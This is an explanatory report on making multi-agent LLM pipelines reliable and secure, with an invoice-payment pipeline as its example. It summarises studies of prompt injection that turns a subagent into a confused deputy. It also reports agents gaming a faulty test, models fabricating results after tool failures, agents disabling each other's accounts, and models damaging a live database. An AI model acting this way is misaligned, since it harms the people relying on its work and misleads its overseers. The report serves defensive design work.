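| Fault | An agent's work contains plausible errors | A message is lost, late, incomplete, altered or out of date |
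| What survives in the best arrangement | Another agent's answer | An undamaged copy of the same evidence |

In both studies, the best arrangement let correct evidence still reach the decision by a route that the fault didn't affect. Neither result supports a general rule that hierarchies are safer than flat groups, or the reverse.

The two kinds of backup protect against different failures, as a calculation shows. Let $a$ be the probability that a worker finds the right evidence, and $q$ the probability that a route delivers it intact. Assume workers and routes fail independently.

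| Wiring | Probability that correct evidence arrives | With $a = 0.9$ and $q = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, one route | $aq$ | 85.5% |
| One worker, two routes | $a\,[1-(1-q)^2]$ | 89.8% |
| Two workers, one route each | $1-(1-aq)^2$ | 97.9% |

Adding more routes can't raise the result above the worker's own 90%. A second worker can also compensate for a mistake by the first but, as with voting, only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

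These figures are also upper limits, because the deciding agent has to recognise which version is right. In the flat system, incomplete evidence made every software repair run fail, although the direct link should have carried the complete version. When the message to the verifier was lost, 79% to 100% of comparable runs succeeded, depending on the model. Receiving part of the evidence was apparently worse than receiving none, perhaps because the deciding agent relied on the incomplete version that the verifier had accepted.

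For the payment pipeline, this suggests sending the contract checker's evidence to the final check both directly and through the orchestrator. Ordinary code should compare the two versions and hold the payment if they differ. That would catch a price the orchestrator had dropped or changed, but not the missing amendment, because both versions would give €62.

### What teams gain and lose without planted faults

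Extra agents and links also affect runs without planted faults. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The tools and task prompts were the same throughout. Each arrangement had roughly the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing to use than a single agent did.

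In the table, "centralized" means an orchestrator with workers, "decentralized" means a flat group of agents that debate, and "hybrid" means the centralized form with some direct communication between workers. The changes are relative to a single agent.

| | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
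| Change in financial analysis | – | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Change in software repair | – | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Change in Minecraft planning | – | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| Extra turns | – | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
| Error amplification estimated from traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only one agent had a necessary job.

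Across all benchmarks and team types, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. The software repair figures are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

The extra links in the hybrid form have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues found coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralized and 3.2% in decentralized ones. Hybrid teams also needed about six times as many turns as a single agent. Zhou and colleagues tested a much simpler extra link, which only delivered another copy of the evidence.

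### The figure of 17.2

The paper's best-known claim is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures cannot describe how much more often teams produce wrong results than single agents do. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The average success rates allow a more direct comparison. Independent teams failed in 63.0% of cases, which is

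$$\frac{0.630}{0.534} = 1.18$$

times the rate of a single agent. For centralized teams, the ratio is 1.01. Kim and colleagues themselves give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this kind of amplification.

The larger figures are instead estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues based them on an analysis of the text in execution traces. Oddly, the estimate is highest for independent workers, even though they don't coordinate and the paper reports no coordination failures for them.

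The estimate also did little to explain which systems succeeded. In a statistical model that included other measures, such as the number of tools and the single agent's success rate, error amplification wasn't a significant predictor on its own ($p = 0.658$) or in combination with the number of tools ($p = 0.332$). It was significant in combination with the single agent's success rate ($p = 0.022$). The researchers used one amplification value per arrangement, so the 260 configurations had only five different values. This makes it hard to separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

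A combiner that doesn't check anything still seems to be a weak design. By another measure in the same paper, factual errors increased by 4.6% with independent workers and fell by an average of 22.7% in teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work. The combiner in this experiment joined the workers' outputs without comparing them, so one that counts votes might have done better.

The most reliable finding is that adding agents tends to bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues' statistical model also identified the best arrangement for 87% of configurations held back from the analysis. In a web search test of three newer language models, however, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid arrangement would perform best.

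### One agent or several

Every handoff can lose evidence, so reducing the number of handoffs can make a pipeline more reliable. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to start with a single agent. According to the guide, some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that better prompts for one agent worked just as well. In Anthropic's tests, several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. In an experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

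At a workshop in 2026, Anthropic recommended folding subagents back into the main agent as models improve. It still saw two good reasons to keep a subagent separate. Subagents can work on many parts of a problem in parallel, and one with a fresh context can review or forecast something without the main agent's influence.

The benefit of subagents may be shrinking, as would be expected from the threshold Kim and colleagues found. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting the later Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results on the web search test BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. Because the tests differ, these results can't show how much of the change is due to better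 models.

The main argument for separate agents is that a single agent has to keep everything in one context. In Anthropic's example, a customer-support agent looks up an order and receives more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history, most of it irrelevant to the customer's technical problem. A subagent could read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that keeping such material out of the orchestrator's context matters more than the time saved by working in parallel. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, bases this on a single incident and calls the work exploratory. But polluted context was also one of the faults that the single agent in *OrchestraBench* never recovered from.

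Because summaries can lose details, Anthropic recommends dividing work according to the information each part requires. The agent that writes a software feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for its decisions. A verifier that only runs those tests can be a separate agent, since it needs little background. Separate agents also make sense when one agent would have to choose among more than about 20 tools, although Anthropic suggests first trying a search function that loads tools only when needed.

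Dividing work among agents also makes it easier to restrict what each one can do. The documentation for Anthropic's coding product lists the ability to enforce constraints on subagents as one of their benefits. A single agent that does everything needs every permission that any step requires.

By these criteria, the payment pipeline needs some of its subagents but not others. A single agent could read the invoice and check it against the contract, because both steps need the same quantities, prices and terms. That would remove a handoff, but one misreading could affect both steps, so the final check would still need its own access to the PDF and the contract. The report doesn't need its own subagent either, since ordinary code can fill in the figures from the log. Payment should stay separate, because an agent that reads files from outside the company shouldn't also be able to send money.

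## Compromised or misleading subagents and the limits on what they can do

An agent that reads outside files shouldn't be able to send money, because someone may have written those files to mislead it. An invoice, web page or tool result can contain instructions to the model that reads it. The model may follow them, because it receives its own instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A subagent that works against its task as a result is compromised.

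An attacker who compromises a subagent can choose errors that pass checks. If a subagent that reads invoices gets one digit of a supplier's bank account wrong, ordinary code will reject the mistake, because European account numbers include two check digits. If hostile text leads the subagent to return a thief's account instead, the number passes because it is genuine, and the quantity, price and total can all be correct too. An attacker can also keep trying. If a verifier has an independent 80% chance of catching each false record, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 89%. An attacker who learns from each rejection should do better still, so a detection rate measured on random errors is a poor guide to how well the verifier will catch deliberate ones.

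The other difference is that agents may treat a compromised subagent's output as instructions. The contract checker's reply can contain a request for payment as well as a finding, and the payment subagent may act on that request even though the checker has no authority to order a payment. Engineers call the payment subagent in this case a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged one misuses.

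Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that carefully crafted attacks on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on average 91% of the time when agents chose one step at a time and 79% when they planned first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, apparently because they followed complex instructions better. Newer models may resist such attacks better, but a pipeline shouldn't depend on that.

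### Why more suspicion isn't enough

In August 2026, Anthropic published two tests of how well its models judge other agents. In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one lies at a fixed rate. The listener gets no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts the honest scouts' reports.

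Anthropic compared the models with a rule that accepts every report and a second rule that ignores the lying scout once two other scouts contradict it. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept its routing accuracy near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule.

In the second test, groups of four agents must pool private facts to find the right option. Only groups of Mythos 5 usually did so. The scenarios included hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. To succeed, the agent with the decisive fact has to recognise its importance and press it, and the others have to believe that agent over an apparent consensus.

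A listener that discounts any claim made by only one agent would do well in the first test because it would ignore the liar, but in the second it would discard the fact that determines the answer. Anthropic concludes that making the listener more suspicious to fix one failure makes the other worse.

A pipeline could use conflicts between reports to distinguish the two cases. The liar's report conflicts with what other scouts saw of the same route, while the private fact conflicts with nothing because nobody else had it. If one contract checker reports an amendment that two others didn't find, the orchestrator should open the amendment and confirm that both companies signed it, rather than simply outvote the checker. This would also expose an invented amendment.

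*Four Bridges* (2026) provides some evidence that suspicion does harm in practice. It describes a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or deceive them. Across 79 runs in which the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that voiced scepticism entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. For Grok 4.6, the figures were 92% and 39%. Scepticism wasn't randomly assigned, so the gap may have other causes. Only 15 of the 237 agents were already due to enter the deadly room under their group's plan, and they were less sceptical than the rest, so doubts arising from such plans probably don't explain the gap.

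*Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups likewise spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member held. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that labels showing who held each fact were enough to make agents with a shared memory give more weight to widely held facts. An orchestrator could keep such labels in the log but leave them out of what the deciding agent reads. It could also collect each subagent's answer before showing that subagent the other answers, since *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) indicates that agents can publish one answer while privately favouring another.

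Track records help an agent decide whom to believe, but they can go out of date. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), which trains agents to use them, warns about relying too much on a once-reliable peer that has since been compromised. For example, a contract checker with 500 correct answers can still be compromised by a hostile file on its next job.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

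Bad behaviour can also spread without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on agents that cheat to pass an automated test. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents were told not to write code to fit particular tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. Those that cheated made the faulty test pass anyway.

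Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round, with code that passed the visible tests labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In live teams, a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too, which could explain part of that gap. Vaid therefore also planted accepted cheats in the record and varied how many there were.

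| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions that told agents their work only had to pass the visible tests to be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given it.

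Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These results may not hold elsewhere, as Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Rejecting a cheat offered limited protection. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. Agents take an "accepted" label as permission, and the code itself gives them a method when every honest program fails. Rejection removes only the permission, because agents can still see the code.

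Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent warned its team in the group chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted into the record. A note in the record, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

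The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a shared message board, though it isn't clear how strongly.

A pipeline's log or memory can work in the same way. Suppose a subagent skips the contract check on a small invoice and the log records "Paid, no errors". A later subagent that reads the log sees both the shortcut and a sign that it is allowed. The pipeline should therefore keep the full log for audits and recovery but show working subagents only the entries they need. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the shared record would also make sense, although Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops shortcuts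 from spreading.

Replacing the agent can also reduce cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

### Limits that don't depend on the model's judgment

Even a careful agent will sometimes rely on a source it shouldn't, so the harness has to limit the damage. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline in which a compromised agent with few privileges tries to influence one with more. It compares a validating agent's judgment with an authorization layer outside the model, which requires a signed token tied to the task. The authorization layer could contain the compromised agent even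 when the validating agent's judgment failed.

Each subagent needs its own account and credentials so that the harness can tell which one made a request and block only that one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which also describes a security product from the company VotalAI, criticises agent frameworks for delegating to subagents without narrowing their authority and for giving tools long-lived credentials that work for anyone who holds them.

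The principle of least privilege gives each subagent only the permissions its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides this principle into five levels, which could look like this in the payment pipeline.

| What the harness limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Available tools | The invoice reader has no payment tool |
| Each use of a tool | The payment tool works only after the final check has passed |
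| Arguments | The payee must be in the supplier register, and the amount must be the approved one |
| Data returned | A contract search returns one supplier's terms, with bank details removed |
| Delegation | A subagent can't give a helper more access than the helper's task requires |

Some systems have a model infer the necessary permissions from the wording of the task. Hostile text could then lead the model to request more permissions than the task needs. It is safer for the harness to set fixed permissions based on the accounts department's request, before any subagent opens an outside file.

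In a pipeline that pays invoices, the subagent that reads them should return a record with fixed fields, and the harness should keep any other text from the PDF out of the payment subagent's context. A compromised reader could still report a false amount, but it couldn't pass on an instruction through a numeric field. The harness can also take the payee's account from the supplier register, so that the payment never uses an account number from the invoice. This approach is less useful for research or report writing, where subagents have to exchange free text. Labelling that text as a quotation may help, but only if the model doesn't follow instructions inside it.

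**Isolated workspaces.** Agents can damage each other's work even when none of them is compromised. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, on a machine that all three could control. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed deliberate interference, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that stopped each other's processes. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. If each agent had worked on its own copy without administrator rights, the conflict would have resulted in three competing proposals.

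If a check suggests that the invoice reader is compromised, the harness should stop using its output and hold back everything that later steps derived from it, which requires a log of the results each step used. Using a fresh reader for each of the twelve invoices limits how much must be held back, because one hostile PDF then puts only one invoice in doubt. If a single reader processed them all in the same context, all twelve are suspect.

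The harness should also cancel the subagent's credentials and any orders still waiting to go out. Credentials that expire within minutes limit the harm if nobody notices the problem. The replacement has to start with a clean context, because a checkpoint of the old conversation would restore the hostile text.

Only one component should be able to change anything outside the pipeline. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a design in which an agent submits a structured request, a policy gate approves or denies it, and a separate executor carries it out if approved. Each approval works once and only for the exact bytes that will run, so an agent can't obtain approval for one action and then perform another. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the design reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%. It also denied 11.1% of legitimate requests.

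### PostgresAI's test with live databases

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports a test of a similar design on Postgres, a widely used database system. PostgresAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells database tools and consulting and wants one engineer to be able to oversee 1,000 database clusters with AI. Its chief executive wrote the report.

The models worked on live clusters of two servers, a primary and a standby that copies it, while other programs used the database. The tasks tested whether the models could recognise commands that are valid but dangerous in production. For example, adding a rule to a table can block every other query on it, and an index that looks unused on the primary may be essential on the standby. The models included Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Haiku 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3.

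Acting alone, the models caused harm 13 times. Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, but in all five of its runs on one task, it restarted the database, violating an unstated requirement. It broke the live primary in three of them. Grok 4.7 removed indexes that looked unused on the primary and crippled a copy that relied on them.

PostgresAI's design divides the work among three components.

```
Analyst (model)    investigates, proposes a change and rehearses it on a clone
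                   has no write access to the live database
       ↓
Auditor (model)    reviews the proposal and measurements from the clone
                   approves it, rejects it or sends it back
       ↓
Actor (program)    applies only the approved steps
                   is the only component that can write to the live database
```

The company replayed the models' recorded changes through this design. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others, which were safe or unclassified.

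The replay included only 13 harmful changes, so the true share that the design would block could be as low as 64%. PostgresAI also describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, so the design hasn't yet been tested on new cases. No model was under attack, either. The result supports using a single, controlled route for changes to protect against honest mistakes, but an attacker could design a change to look harmless on the clone.

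The choice of model for the Auditor matters a great deal. GLM-5.3 approved a change after it ran quickly on a small table, although the change would have locked a large one. Haiku 5.5 was too sensitive to noisy measurements from the clone and blocked almost everything.

In the payment pipeline, the existing subagents could serve as the Analyst. The Auditor could be a separate model with access to the PDF and the contract, and the Actor could be ordinary code that has the only bank credentials. The pipeline has no equivalent of the clone, because a bank's test system can confirm that an order has the right format but not that the supplier is owed the money.

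### What the limits cost

If the payment pipeline wrongly denied requests at the rate Jing measured, it would hold about 111 of every 1,000 legitimate payments, compared with about three at PostgresAI's rate. The two tests used different tasks, so the pipeline's actual rate could differ from both, but the gap is large enough to affect whether people keep the protection switched on.

False denials also make real attacks harder to spot. If one invoice in 1,000 were hostile, more than 99% of denials at Jing's rates would concern legitimate payments. A reviewer might approve over a hundred held payments before reaching one from an attacker. In Safin and colleagues' pipeline, adding an observer reduced false alarms about hijacked agents from 49% to 7% without weakening the limits on execution.

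Isolation can make agents less useful, because they may lose access to information they need. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier isolation system, IsolateGPT, lowered task success by up to 34%, while the paper's own access-control system, SEAgent, did as well as an unprotected agent. SEAgent's developers ran that comparison themselves, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from IsolateGPT's particular design.

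These measurements are hard to compare because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the field has no agreed criteria. The paper recommends reporting false denials, delay and the burden on users alongside the number of attacks prevented. An operator can collect the same figures by running the limits for a few weeks in a trial mode, in which the harness logs the actions it would have denied but does not block them. Existing safeguards would have to stay on during the trial.

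The strictest limits belong on the payment tool. Suppliers usually allow weeks for payment, so holding a valid order for a day does little harm, whereas money sent to a thief may never come back. If the subagent that searches contracts can't change anything or send data outside the company, a gate that denied one in nine of its searches would do more harm than good, because each denied search could hide an amendment and cause the kind of overpayment the pipeline is supposed to prevent.

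## Working with a part missing: reduced service, safe stops and handing over to people

When a gate denies a contract search, or the search fails permanently, the orchestrator has to decide what to do without it. It can deliver a partial result and state what is missing, use a weaker substitute, carry on with work that changes nothing outside the pipeline, stop safely, or bring in a person.

### Going on or stopping

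The choice between reduced service, a safe stop and handing over to a person depends mostly on whether the next step can be correct without the missing part, whether the company could undo the next action, and whether the remaining evidence establishes the same fact the missing part would have.

| What is missing | Essential to the next step? | Next action reversible? | Remaining evidence sufficient? | What the orchestrator does |
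|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service that emails suppliers | No | No, it is a payment | Yes | Pays, and lists the suppliers it hasn't told |
| The subagent that writes the report | No | Yes | Yes, in the log | Has ordinary code fill in a plain template |
| The contract search, while the signed contract and every amendment are in a folder | Yes | No | Yes | Reads the folder, runs the usual final check and pays |
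| The contract search, with only last month's copy left | Yes | No | No | Pays the other invoices, holds this one and names the gap |
| The same search, when the next action is only to draft an order | Yes | Yes | No | Drafts the order, marks it unchecked and sends nothing |
| The log in which the harness records payment orders | Yes, for every payment | No | No | Stops the run before the next payment |
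| A way to tell which of two signed contracts applies | Yes | No | No | Holds the invoice and calls a person |

The pipeline never sends a payment without sufficient evidence. How much other work has to wait depends on how many invoices need the missing part. Calling a person only makes sense if that person can supply that part.

Removing parts one at a time can show which are essential. *PublicAgent* (2025) did this with a system that answers questions from public data. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the system often produced nothing useful. Without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, it still produced an answer, but a worse one. Payments need a stricter test than whether the run finished, because a pipeline without its contract checker would still pay every invoice, making the checker look optional.

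Substitutes need the same caution, including answers from memory like those some agents gave in the tests by Iannillo and colleagues. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, falls back to retrying with a single agent if a run with several agents fails. In the payment pipeline, that single agent should only read and draft, so payment stays separate.

### How a gap disappears from a summary

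Holding an invoice counts as declared reduced service only if the accounts department learns about it. Suppose eleven contract checks return "matches" and the twelfth returns a success code with an empty result. An agent that combines the twelve replies into a short summary could easily report that the invoices match their contracts, because the empty reply gives it nothing to summarise.

Whether a failed tool call returns an error or a success code greatly affects how honestly a model reports the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for a value it couldn't get elsewhere, such as an account balance. The tool never returned a usable value. When it returned an error, the model never misreported the failure under their main prompt. When it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of responses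 either presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining. Some of these repeated "[REDACTED]" as the answer, which is less misleading than an invented balance. Similarly, in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of cases, while outright denials tended to produce honest reports of failure.

Agents can also mistake an empty result for a finding. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs that ended with an empty tool result. The user received a false negative in 41% of them and an invented figure in 12%. Agents tried another search term in 11 runs but never succeeded. A contract checker could likewise search under the wrong supplier name and report that there are no amendments.

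Even when a subagent reports a gap, the warning can get lost before it reaches the top of the pipeline. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 550 cases in which a research agent received exactly one search result, and estimated that the agent's next message carried the result forward 57% of the time. Many of those results were probably irrelevant, so warnings may fare better. At the same rate, only about a third of warnings would survive two rounds of summarising.

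### Fields that keep the gap visible

A required field gives the model a place to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited had a prompt with instructions for handling a tool failure.

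*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller version on six models. Each of 100 tasks began with a tool that had visibly failed, and people labelled the 3,600 responses.

| Instruction to the model | False claims of success | Fabricated details | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unobserved | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
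| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The experiment can't show which part of the last instruction helped, because its wording and format changed together. Every task involved a failed tool, so the experiment also can't show whether the fields make agents report failures that didn't happen.

Most of the false claims came from tasks that put pressure on the model. Under the basic instruction, the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85% of responses to forced-choice requests. An orchestrator that accepts only "match" or "no match" creates much the same pressure, so the contract checker needs a third option, "not checked".

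For the twelfth invoice, the record could look like this:

```
invoice         2238
status          not checked
missing input   amendments since 1 March (search returned nothing)
source          contract V-118, clause 4
confidence      price found, but not confirmed as current
next action     hold and search again at 14:00
```

Here, "confidence" describes what the evidence covers, because a reader can't check a score of 0.95 given without explanation. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) similarly separates resolved items from unresolved ones when it combines results. When it restarts after a failed attempt, it keeps only facts that come with a word-for-word quotation and a source.

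Ordinary code should fill in as much of the record as possible. If the harness sends out twelve checks and receives eleven usable replies, it can record the gap itself and copy that entry into the report, without relying on the combining agent to mention it. The record will still omit any gap that no component has detected. For example, a subagent that searches an incomplete index without detecting the problem will enter "none" under missing input.

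### Gray failure and MeshHeal

An agent can also suffer a gray failure, in which it still responds but has become persistently worse, perhaps because of a fault in the model's servers or a stale memory. One wrong answer doesn't establish a gray failure, since healthy agents make mistakes too.

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of agents that has no orchestrator and relies on neighbours to review each other's work. The reviews serve two purposes, on different timescales.

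Within a task, a neighbouring agent with the right ability scores each output three times from 0 to 1, and the median counts. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers score the output, exchange explanations and score it again. If their average is still 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write corrections, and a combined version replaces the original before any other agent uses it.

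**Across tasks,** the system compares each agent's scores with those of healthy neighbours on the same type of work. Let $\bar{x}$ be the agent's average shortfall over its last eight reviews, and let $m$ and $p_{25}$ be the median and 25th percentile of the same average among healthy neighbours. The system calculates

$$z = \frac{\bar{x}-m}{\max(m-p_{25},\;0.10)}.$$

If healthy neighbours have a median of 0 and a 25th percentile of −0.05, an agent that averages 0.25 below its peers has $z = 0.25/0.10 = 2.5$. When $z$ is 1.2 or more, the agent is on watch and two reviewers check everything it produces. After two consecutive values of 2 or more, the system isolates the agent and gives it only an occasional test task instead of ordinary work. The agent can return if it scores well on these tests.

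In the main experiment, six agents solved reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge problems. Halfway through, the researchers replaced gpt-oss-120b with the far weaker Llama 3.2 1B in two of the agents. MeshHeal then solved 83.9% of the problems, using 51,000 tokens per problem. The best alternative, a voting system called Symphony, solved 80.7% using 115,000. In a second test, where agents degraded and recovered at different times, MeshHeal and Symphony were almost equally accurate (81.2% and 80.6%), and MeshHeal again used about half as many tokens. The evidence is therefore stronger for the reduction in tokens than for the gain in accuracy.

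Isolation took an average of 8 tasks for one agent and 12 for the other. After the researchers restored the original model, the agents needed about 45 more tasks to return to normal work. In a pipeline that handles twelve invoices a day, a degraded contract checker could work through most of a day's batch before isolation, then sit idle for almost four days after its repair. In the meantime, the pipeline relies on the reviews within each task, which protect it only partly. In one audit, the correction step fixed 15 of 32 wrong answers and made one of 32 right answers wrong.

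Comparing agents with their peers avoided false alarms. With one pair of models, a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents, while peer comparison isolated none of them and still found both degraded ones.

A system that Chen and colleagues included for comparison, which sent every task through one manager, solved 65.9% of mathematics problems when only a worker was degraded and 13.5% when only the manager was. This is the most worrying result for an orchestrated pipeline. An orchestrator can isolate a weak subagent, but to isolate a weak orchestrator, the operator needs a replacement and an outside check that triggers the switch.

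Peer comparison also needs healthy peers. If all the agents use the same model and that model gets worse, they decline together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

### Three faults behind Claude's responses

In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping bugs of this kind on its own servers, which it describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

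| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; first fix on 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, from 25 August; rolled back on 4 September; probably also some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

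The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so retrying within the same conversation would probably not have helped.

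Outage monitoring doesn't detect answers that arrive normally but are worse. Anthropic also ran quality evaluations, but these missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to that day's load balancing change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident record, credits detailed user reports with helping the company isolate the bugs.

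A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of test cases wrong, and misrouting raises that to 40% for the affected requests. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall error rate rises by only 0.24 percentage points, and it takes roughly 62,500 test cases for that rise to equal twice the standard error. If 16% of requests are affected, about 160 test cases are enough.

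Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on its production systems, but it had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Anthropic's coding product to three changes made in March and April 2026. One was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and finding the cause took over a week. A pipeline that waits for someone's approval can easily be idle for an hour, so its operator should test resumed runs as well as fresh ones.

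An operator can't inspect the provider's servers but can run the old test invoices through the live connection every day, not only after a model update. Unlike a comparison between agents, this would show a decline even if all of them got worse together.

### Read-only work and a finished brief

A pipeline that can't safely act can still do much useful work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, uses it to investigate alarms in the team's own service. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put the rest behind approval gates. The agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts.

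In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis that listed the affected customers, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended action. Each claim linked to the query behind it. The engineer on call read the brief, made the decision and typed one sentence.

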